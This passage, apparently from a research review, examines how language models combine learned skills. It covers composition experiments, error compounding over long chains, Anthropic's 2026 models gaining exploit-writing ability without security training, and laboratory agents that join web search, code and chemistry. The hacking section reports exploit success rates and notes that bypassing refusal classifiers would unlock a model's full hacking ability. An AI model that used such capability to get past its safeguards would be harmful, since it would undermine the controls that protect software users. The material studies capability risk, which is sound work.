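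One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial, meaning the ordinary numbers that make it equal zero. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1), so the answer is *x*² + 1. A model that used its two skills one after the other would get this wrong. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so comparing the roots would not reveal the common factor. The model has to treat factors of a polynomial like factors of a whole number, which neither set of exercises taught. Sun and colleagues chose such problems so that applying the skills in turn would not be enough.

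However, the model had not always mastered both skills. On one kind of pattern-matching problem, training raised its accuracy only from 6 to 22 percent, which would limit its score on any combination that used this skill. Training on the separate skills helped most when they were closely related, improving the combined score by as much as 15 points.

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They trained small models of about 45 million weights from scratch on two operations. One replaced each symbol in a string with another from a fixed table, and the other moved the first symbol to the end. In pretraining, the model performed either operation twice in a row, but never one followed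 by the other. It then got 0 percent of the mixed problems right, and GRPO left the score at 0 even when the model practised on the mixed problems themselves.

The researchers then repeated the pretraining with a small share of mixed problems included. When these made up 2.5 percent of the examples, or about 1.7 million, the model got 75 percent of the mixed problems right. GRPO now improved accuracy by up to 10 points.

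Ni and colleagues also derived a formula for the best result that such training can achieve. Let *Q* be the share of attempts that were correct before training. After ideal training, the share is

*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*),

where *a* is a number above 1 that depends on how far the training allows the model to move from its starting point. Suppose *a* is 100. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would reach about 9 percent, and one that was right once in a million would reach only about 0.01 percent. If *Q* is exactly zero the result is zero, however large *a* is, because the training has no successful attempt to strengthen.

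The formula is less discouraging than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so *a* had no upper limit in their experiment. In practice, the training then needs only an occasional success to build on. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem, so even a model that is right only 1 percent of the time would succeed at least once on about 15 percent of the problems.

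### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had learned before the experiment began. The Llama model had trained on a great deal of text, including computer code, in which one function often takes another's output as its input. Yuan and colleagues wrote their problems in the same notation. The model had probably seen functions applied in turn many times, so it needed to learn only how to do this with the new functions. The models that Ni and colleagues built from scratch had seen only short strings of symbols. Their failure is good evidence that learning individual skills doesn't automatically teach a model to combine them, but weak evidence about any commercial model.

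The second difference is whether the model practised on combinations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's models failed because their training never rewarded them for combining skills. Their own results fit this, since reinforcement learning on single functions barely improved performance on chains of three. But OMEGA's problems also required a different kind of combination. A string problem gives the functions to apply and their order, while the polynomial problem requires the solver to adapt one skill to work with another. Practice on pairs might not have been enough for that, and none of these experiments tested whether it would be.

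Practice on combinations does help in ordinary mathematics when the combination is a chain. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. One problem is to find the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 2 + 5 = 7. In the joined version, this sum is *X*, *Y* is 6 less than *X*, and *Y* replaces a number in another problem. A model that gets the first part wrong will almost always get the final answer wrong too.

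The researchers trained four sizes of the Chinese model Qwen on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones:

| Model size (weights) | Three-part accuracy after practice on single problems | After practice on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Xu and colleagues checked several other explanations on the smallest model, using six standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The model averaged 28.1 percent after training on single problems and 30.3 percent after training on the same number of joined problems. Placing two unconnected problems in one prompt lowered the average to 24.8 percent, so the longer prompts did not cause the improvement. Supplying the intermediate value gave an average of 28.0 percent, which suggests that the model benefited from having to find the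 value and use it.

Joining problems together also made ones that a model had already mastered useful for training again. Training a partly trained model on joined versions of 7,200 problems that it solved on every attempt raised its average score by 2.7 points, while further training on the originals raised it by only 0.4. Joining physics problems to mathematics problems also worked better than training on the two subjects separately.

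The left-hand column of the table shows that the models already solved between 40 and 70 percent of the three-part problems before any practice on joined problems. Their earlier training had evidently taught them a good deal about combining steps. Someone who wanted a model to combine harmless skills for a harmful purpose might therefore need no extra training, as long as each step was familiar to the model and the order was clear.

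### The shape of the combination

He et al. compared different ways of combining skills in one experiment. They drew each task as a diagram, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that uses its result. The simplest tasks were chains that repeated one operation, such as inserting items into a list. Other chains mixed insertions with deletions. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model had to combine.

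In one mixed-chain problem, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on single operations of this kind and another copy on whole sequences, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30.

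Practice on single operations improved performance on those operations, but it helped little with chains that repeated one operation and hardly at all with chains that mixed different ones. On branching tasks, the model performed the separate steps nearly perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Practice on whole tasks improved performance on those tasks and usually on single operations too. Two models from other developers behaved the same way on mixed chains. In a small trial with software tools, practice on requests that needed one tool call also didn't transfer well to requests that needed several.

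He and colleagues attribute this partly to situations that arise in the middle of a task. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of single operations right and fails only on the 1 percent that involve lists longer than those it usually practises on. If every long task produces such a list at some point, the model will fail every long task. Testing the skills separately would not reveal this, nor would it reveal when a model combines its skills well.

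Whether a model could learn to solve a Countdown puzzle also depended on the shape of the solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements they had never encountered. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 50 − (3 × (4 + 5)). This may be partly because a model that writes from left to right has to choose the 50 before it has written the rest.

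### Following a recipe and finding one

Most of these tests specify which skills the model should combine. Someone who asks for a withheld skill may not know the steps, in which case the model has to choose them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* identifies this as a separate difficulty, because the model has to recognise that a task combines several skills and match each part to a skill it has.

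Reinforcement learning can help a model choose which learned method to use. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic in a number system with unfamiliar symbols. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result, which suits working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers taught some copies of the model only one method and other copies both, with examples that used the two methods at random.

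All the copies began with about 80 percent accuracy on short problems. The researchers then trained them on longer ones with reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60 percent, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50 percent. The copies that had learned both methods got at least 95 percent right, having learned which method suited each problem without being told how to choose.

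Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new method emerging during training. This seems to conflict with the claim of Abdulsalam and colleagues that reinforcement learning builds new strategies, but the two groups may mean different things by "new". The word can describe a useful sequence of old steps or, in a much stronger sense, a way of reasoning that uses none of them. Developers have reason to worry about new sequences too, because many dangerous skills are sequences of ordinary steps.

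### Silent and written steps

A model can also combine facts, with or without writing down the steps. Suppose it has learned from separate documents that Rachel Carson was born in 1907 and that Theodore Roosevelt was president in 1907. A user asks who was president when Carson was born. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can write "1907" and then only has to recall who was president that year. If it has to answer immediately, it must retrieve the year inside the network, early enough for the remaining layers to find the president. Because a network has a fixed number of layers, it can only do a limited number of steps without writing them down, whereas written reasoning can continue for pages.

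A correct answer given without writing out the steps doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because some document may have stated that Carson was born under Roosevelt. Tests with invented facts avoid this problem, and they suggest that combining facts silently is difficult. In the experiments on hidden functions, GPT-3.5 had to apply one function to the result of another without written working, and it barely beat the baseline. In research on silent reasoning cited by He and colleagues, practice on the separate facts mainly helped networks learn the combination faster and did not determine whether they learned it.

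Written reasoning helps only if the model writes down the right steps. The models in the string experiments explained their answers, but those that had not practised on pairs often described one function carefully and never mentioned the other. Strict formats can also lower accuracy. In preliminary tests by He and colleagues, models gave fewer correct final answers when they had to report each intermediate result.

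Leading models now reason at length before answering, so the limits on reasoning without writing out the steps do not necessarily hinder someone trying to recover a skill. The models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose later levels build on earlier ones, show that they can also combine things they have just learned.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Every extra step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. Modest improvements in single steps can therefore turn a model that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds:

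| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In *Composition-RL*, for example, the smallest model's accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40 to 69 percent. An improvement of 15 points on each part, from about 74 to about 89 percent, would be enough to produce this 29-point rise.

Accuracy on real chains can be much lower than this arithmetic predicts. At 90 percent accuracy per function, the string model should have solved 81 percent of pairs, 73 percent of chains of three and 66 percent of chains of four. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it scored 64, about 30 and 15 percent, so each function after the second roughly halved its accuracy. The later steps were probably harder. The model had learned the functions on strings of 3 to 10 letters, but some functions double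 a string's length or fill it with brackets, so the model must apply the next function to a very unfamiliar input.

Error correction can make a chain of steps more reliable. Suppose that a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and that a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and never rejects a correct step. If the model repeats every rejected step, it finishes each step correctly about 98.9 percent of the time. Its chance of completing ten steps correctly rises from about 35 percent to about 90 percent, and it needs only about 11 attempts in total instead of 10. If the check caught only half of the mistakes, the chance of completing ten steps would still rise to about 58 percent.

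A model can make its work worse by checking it badly. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of steps right, then reviews its work, correcting half of its mistakes but also replacing one correct step in ten with a wrong one. Its accuracy per step falls to 86 percent, and its chance of getting ten steps in a row right falls from 35 to 22 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, had a similar problem. Sun and colleagues examined its wrong answers to the simplest OMEGA problems and found that in about 38 percent of cases it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In other cases it went from one mistaken approach to another without recovering.

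As problems about matrices (grids of numbers) got harder, DeepSeek-R1 calculated less and guessed more. The share of its reasoning that consisted of actual calculation fell from about 65 percent at the easiest level to below 40 percent at the hardest one tested. The calculations it did carry out were, if anything, more accurate on the harder problems, so its failures were not simply an accumulation of small slips. Checking each step can't help when a model stops calculating, but a user can tell it to continue or have it write a program that does the calculation.

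Repeating a step also works only if a new attempt could succeed where the last one failed. A model that misunderstands one of the functions will misapply it every time, and if it checks its own work, it will probably approve the mistake. An outside check can reject the error but can't supply the missing knowledge. Error correction therefore helps most when a model has all the component skills but uses them unreliably, and very little when it lacks one of them.

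The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far reliable checking can extend a chain of reasoning. A model that made one mistake per million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without an error in a single pass. Lean's checks let Claude and Alpöge find and repair mistakes without starting again.

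## Hacking ability in models not trained for it

Breaking into software is a dangerous skill that a model might develop by combining harmless ones. Most of the work is programming, and an attacker can check each step by running the program. Anthropic's 2026 releases show how this skill developed, because the company commented on how much security training several of its models had.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train" it to hack. They attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work for a long time without help). Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive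 work.

### From two exploits to 181

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working way to misuse it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found a set of vulnerabilities in version 147 of Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues then asked models to turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more. Anthropic later gave the total as 250 attempts, which puts the success rate at under 1 percent for Opus 4.6 and about 72 percent for Mythos Preview.

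The test was easier than attacking a real browser. The models worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the protective layers that surround it on a user's computer, and started from crashes another model had already found.

In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues had the models search for flaws themselves at about 7,000 places in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst failure the models could cause on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and no higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed.

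Outside testers also found a large improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

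Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### The ordinary skills involved

Most of the skills needed for hacking are ones programmers use every day. An attacker has to read a large amount of someone else's code and work out what it does, including in situations its author never considered. They guess where it might go wrong, run it, compare the result with the guess and try again, as a programmer does when tracking down a bug. Building an exploit also takes careful programming and a coherent plan with many steps, each of which depends on the last.

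Finding a security flaw is closer to ordinary programming than exploiting one is. A developer who finds a crash usually wants to fix it and has no reason to work out how an attacker could use it. Exploitation therefore depends more on specialist knowledge, which people have built up over decades and written about at length.

Mythos Preview worked without internet access and usually started from a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

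Mythos Preview can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered, but it could have learned the method from its training data. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is better evidence that the model can devise a method. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build a test called ExploitBench, and another specialist had privately discussed a plan for exploiting a certain flaw and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan. Lee wrote that no public information existed on the specific technique. The model must have put it together from more general knowledge, though it probably had a great deal of that.

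### How large the jump was

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

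Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of the flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

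General improvements had the clearest effect on writing exploits, the more specialised half of the work, partly because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and had less room to improve there. Another reason is that an exploit is a long chain of steps, so gains at each step multiply. If an exploit took 20 steps and every one had to succeed, raising the success rate per step from about 79 to about 98 percent would raise the overall success rate from 0.8 to 72 percent.

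Anthropic's other models fit this explanation, because their partial successes rose well before their complete ones. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's index of overall capability, which he attributes to its size. If it had been ahead only in hacking, its lead would have been harder to explain by general progress.

### An attempt to reduce the skill

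The week after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model for general use. In the release announcement, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to lower them while leaving other skills intact. It did not describe the method there or say how well it worked.

Opus 4.7's scores show little sign of a reduction in hacking ability. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards, Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of one set of hacking exercises, the same as Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 73 percent, against 74 percent for Opus 4.6. It completed a Firefox exploit in 1.2 percent of attempts (three successes), against 0.8 percent (two successes)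 for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 partially succeeded in 22.8 percent of its attempts on Firefox. Opus 4.7's rate was well above that, but sources differ on the figure. Mowshowitz gives 45.2 percent, while Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) gives 35.2 percent for partial and complete successes together. The two figures may come from different runs, or one may be a misprint.

Other skills improved at the same time. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6 percent on a test of reasoning about office documents, up from 57.1 percent.

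If hacking ability normally rises with programming ability, then keeping it level would count as a partial success. But the evidence that it stayed level is weak. A model that already scores 96 percent has almost no room to improve, and finished Firefox exploits were too rare in both models for a difference of one to mean anything. Cheng and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 could exploit a cryptocurrency program that no other model they tested, except Mythos Preview, could exploit. To measure what the reduction achieved, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without it. The Decoder's statement that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" the model's cyber capabilities fairly describes the intention, but the scores don't show that the reduction worked.

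Blocking requests had a far larger effect. Anthropic's classifiers cut Opus 4.7's score on CyberGym from 73.1 to 7.1 percent and the score of its successor, Opus 4.8, from 78.8 to 1.0 percent. Both models scored zero on the Firefox test with the classifiers on. But anyone who got past the classifiers or stole the model could still use its full hacking ability.

### Leaving the training out

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, but that the model had still improved substantially at them by becoming more capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is worded slightly more weakly, stating that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill "likely" came from general improvements.

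The table compares Opus 5 with other models on three tests, all without safeguards. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit. The last column shows results from a later, harder version of the open-source test, with about 830 targets.

| Model (2026) | Anthropic's account of security training | Firefox, complete exploits | ExploitBench, average points | Open-source targets under complete control |
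|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | no explicit training | 70.8% | 9.90 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | tried to reduce the skill | 1.2% | 3.66 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | avoided | 8.8% | 5.56 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | unclear | 88.4% | 10.80 | 13 |
| Opus 5 (July) | avoided | 52.4% | 10.14 | 4 |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 offer the most informative comparison because Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on a demanding software engineering test. It also produced 131 complete Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, up from 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from two. If Anthropic's account is accurate, hacking ability grew quickly even though the company avoided training for it.

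Avoiding the training may still have slowed the development of hacking ability. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 percent of the open-source targets, close to Mythos 5's 80 percent, but took complete control of far fewer. The two models are comparable on many general tests, so programming ability alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 did not, or some other advantage that the tests don't measure. Any delay was short, though. Three and a half months after judging Mythos Preview too capable for general release, Anthropic put Opus 5 on general sale, with classifiers to block dangerous uses. Opus 5 slightly exceeded Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

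Anthropic also gave early versions of Opus 5 to the AI Security Institute, which tested them on three simulated networks. Opus 5 completed one of these, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts. The institute called this result comparable to Mythos Preview's, presumably meaning the later version of that model, since the first published result for Mythos Preview was 3 of 10.

Opus 5 did not complete the other two networks. "Doing Life" resembles "The Last Ones" but has basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. On "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, Opus 5 achieved three of the five goals in its best attempts. Only Mythos Preview has completed that network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

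The institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them. Anthropic says Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation, but the tests measure different skills. The simulated networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker mainly needs persistence and broad knowledge of familiar mistakes. ExploitBench and the Firefox test require the model to build a difficult exploit from a single flaw.

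Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 5, "likely emerges from its general capabilities". Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and finished 3.3 percent of a set of simulated attacks, compared with 33.7 percent for Opus 5. Hacking ability therefore varied widely among models with no reported security training.

Later in the year, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model and that only vetted organisations get the Mythos version. For its strongest models, Anthropic therefore controls who may use their cyber skills instead of relying on the models to lack them.

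### Untrained and withheld

None of this shows that a model recovered a withheld ability. Anthropic says that it avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but it has not said that it removed writing about security from the text the model learned from. If that writing remained, the model could have learned about hacking from it, and the subject was not withheld.

As far as is known, writing about computer security stayed in Opus 5's training data. Anthropic describes the data as a mixture of public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. It mentions removing duplicates and using classifiers to clean the data, but not removing security texts. This is not conclusive, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the model's training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. But if Anthropic had filtered out a subject as large as computer security, it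 would have had good reason to say so in a passage about limiting the model's hacking ability.

Opus 5's training data therefore probably included security textbooks, descriptions of past attacks and the code of many real exploits. Applying known techniques is much easier for a model than working them out from the principles of programming. The *Deep Ignorance* models lacked this advantage because their developers had removed nearly every document on the subject from the training data.

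Even the exercises may not have been entirely absent. Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, so a model that practises repairing software will encounter them even if the task isn't labelled as security. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic does not define "cyber task" in its announcement. If the term covers only attacks, the model may have had a great deal of practice at defensive work. It may also have learned from the material that other models generated, because a model that is good at finding flaws could pass on some of its habits in the programming solutions it writes.

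The three phrases that Anthropic used also differ in meaning. "Did not explicitly train" and "did not deliberately train" both allow for plenty of incidental practice. "Intentionally avoided" suggests that the company took steps to keep such tasks out, but it has not described those steps. Outsiders cannot check any of these statements.

Evidence from another developer somewhat supports the explanation. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, and that the institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. But the institute tests finished models, so it can observe that hacking and programming improve together, but not which exercises OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5.

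These releases are therefore good evidence that a developer can't rely on leaving out security exercises to keep a strong programming model from learning to hack, at least if the model has read about hacking. They provide little evidence about what would happen if text about hacking were also left out of its training.

### A true omission experiment

To find out, a developer would have to train four models of the same design from scratch, two on all the usual text and two on the same text without security writing. All four would then get the same programming practice, but only one in each pair would also practise on security tasks. Comparing the two models without security practice would show what the security writing contributes. Comparing the models within each pair would show what security practice adds, and whether it can make up for the missing text.

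The models would have to be large. Sonnet 5 had presumably read about security and still produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, so an experiment with models at its level would show no difference on that test even if the reading mattered a great deal. Few organisations could afford to train four models at the level of Opus 5 for a comparison.

Deciding what to delete from the training data would also be difficult. Descriptions of attacks are easy to recognise, but programming manuals explain which mistakes are dangerous, and the version histories of public code often show a program before and after someone fixed a flaw. A filter that removed all of this would remove much of what teaches a model to write safe software. The experimenters could try a narrow filter and a broad one, then measure how much hacking and ordinary programming ability each removed.

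Researchers could follow Anthropic and test the models on vulnerabilities that nobody had discovered before training ended, with no internet access and software to judge success. They should score finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately, and report the number of attempts and the cost. They could then put a security textbook in the prompt. If the filtered model immediately caught up with the unfiltered one, removing security texts from the training data would protect only against users who had no such book.

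The filtered model would probably still be good at finding flaws, which is very similar to debugging, but much worse at exploiting them. If it were good at both, that would be far stronger evidence of recovery than anything in Anthropic's 2026 releases. Anthropic's removable modules could make the experiment cheaper, because a single training run produces a model both with and without the subject. But the models Anthropic has reported results for are probably too small to write a difficult exploit, even with the module in place.

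## Laboratory agents that join web search, code and chemistry

People who worry about combined skills cite laboratory work more often than hacking. They argue that searching the web, writing programs and planning chemistry are each harmless, but that a system that did all three might be able to do something dangerous. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, was the first clear demonstration that a general language model could combine these skills. It describes Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned two textbook reactions and wrote the program for a robot to carry them out.

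### Two reactions from one request

GPT-4 acted as a planner with four commands. One passed a question to a second language model, which searched the web for an answer. The others looked up equipment manuals, ran calculations and sent programs to the laboratory equipment. Each result went into the planner's prompt before it chose its next command.

Coscientist's task was to carry out a Suzuki reaction and a Sonogashira reaction, two standard ways of joining carbon atoms. It used a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured drops between the small wells of a plastic plate. One plate held stock solutions, and Coscientist had to work out which ones each reaction needed.

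| Stage | What Coscientist did | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the two reactions and their usual conditions, often on Wikipedia | Web search and reading |
| 2 | Chose which of the available chemicals to combine | Chemistry |
| 3 | Calculated how much of each to use | Arithmetic |
| 4 | Wrote a program for the robot | Programming |
| 5 | Found that it had used a wrong name for a heater command, and consulted the manual | Debugging |
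| 6 | Corrected the program, which then ran successfully | Programming |

Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

Boiko and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions and tools but did not train it further for any of these stages. OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-4's training, which may well have included programs for this make of robot. But the robot's heating module came out after the training data ended, so the data can't have contained a program for this exact job.

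People still chose the four commands, wrote the planner's instructions, stocked the plate and moved plates by hand. Boiko and colleagues say that no human made decisions during the experiment, but people had already named the reactions in the request, and the short list of chemicals ruled out most mistakes. In a separate exercise, Coscientist needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light before it could identify coloured liquids from measurements. The reaction experiment is good evidence that a model can combine skills to follow a known recipe, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could devise one.

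At about the same time, Bran, Cox and colleagues built a similar system, ChemCrow, by connecting GPT-4 to 18 chemistry programs (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024). It planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that experts had designed the workflow and concludes that such studies "do not establish an unattended general scientist".

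### Thousands of recipes for one protein

The successor with the best measurements is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which has an automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a standard test protein with cell extracts instead of living cells. The model proposed recipes, software rejected any that the equipment couldn't carry out, and robots mixed the rest and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

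Over six months the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes, or about 160 a day. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 a gram of the best published method. Per litre, the new mixture cost about 23 percent less than the old one and yielded 27 percent more protein.

Ginkgo's staff also contributed to this result. Halfway through, they improved the cell extract and the DNA that encodes the protein, and nobody measured how much those changes helped. They also reformulated solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly, bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and loaded and unloaded the machines. The $698 figure comes from another group's paper, and conditions may have differed between the laboratories.

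The project also suited a machine unusually well because robots could measure success as a number in thousands of small wells. OpenAI gave similar reasons for using a common DNA-joining reaction in another laboratory test of its models, saying that the reaction has well-defined components and a clear quantity to improve.

Automated laboratories can also misjudge their results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became well known in 2023 for producing new ones, but a January 2026 correction revised claims about how novel the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a system can work together, and doesn't rely on its count of new materials.

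A Google prototype had a similar problem but caught it, according to a Chinese news report by Zhang Mengran (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. The system designed molecules to recognise a particular protein, had a robot test them and at one point appeared to have found better ones. The next test included control samples, which showed that the molecules weren't recognising the protein at all. The system changed its design rules, and the following round went better. Scientists still review its designs, check its protocols and supervise the robot.

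### Lids, caps and a conducting gel

Ginkgo's robots handle standard plates in machines made for automation, but ordinary laboratories are full of bottles, dishes and doors made for human hands. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol control of a robot arm and asked it to lift the lid of a dish, take the cap off a bottle and open an incubator door. The model wrote its own programs and succeeded at all three tasks, though it never got the door open in one of the two laboratories where it was tested. Its first grip on the bottle cap took 49 minutes in one laboratory and 62 minutes in the other.

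The model did, however, adapt better than a neural network that the researchers had trained on demonstrations from the second laboratory. That network could remove the cap there but failed in the first laboratory.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn laboratory skills separately and then combine them. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 operate a robot arm at a bench with a balance, a hot plate and an instrument for electrical measurements. In separate sessions it learned to pour a set weight of liquid, heat a beaker, divide water between two dishes and calibrate the electrical measurements. The model's weights never changed, but it saved programs and notes after each session and read them at the start of the next.

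Some of what the agent saved was the kind of skill people usually learn by practice. While dividing the water, it measured about 0.8 grams still arriving after it had stopped pouring, so it saved a rule to stop that much short of the target. It failed to get the right amount into both dishes in each of its first three runs, but succeeded in the next two. It also had no program for the electrical instrument, so it read the manufacturer's help files, wrote one, and completed a first measurement within 15 minutes.

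For the last task, the agent used 13 of its 14 saved programs to make and test an electrically conducting gel. The job took 3 hours and 39 minutes, not counting waits for the human operator, and met all eight of the researchers' criteria. One of the two gels conducted as well as one the researchers made by hand, and the other conducted better. This is composition in the physical world, using components that the agent had worked out itself at the bench. However, the researchers had specified the goal, quantities and temperatures, and the operator refilled containers and changed cables on request.

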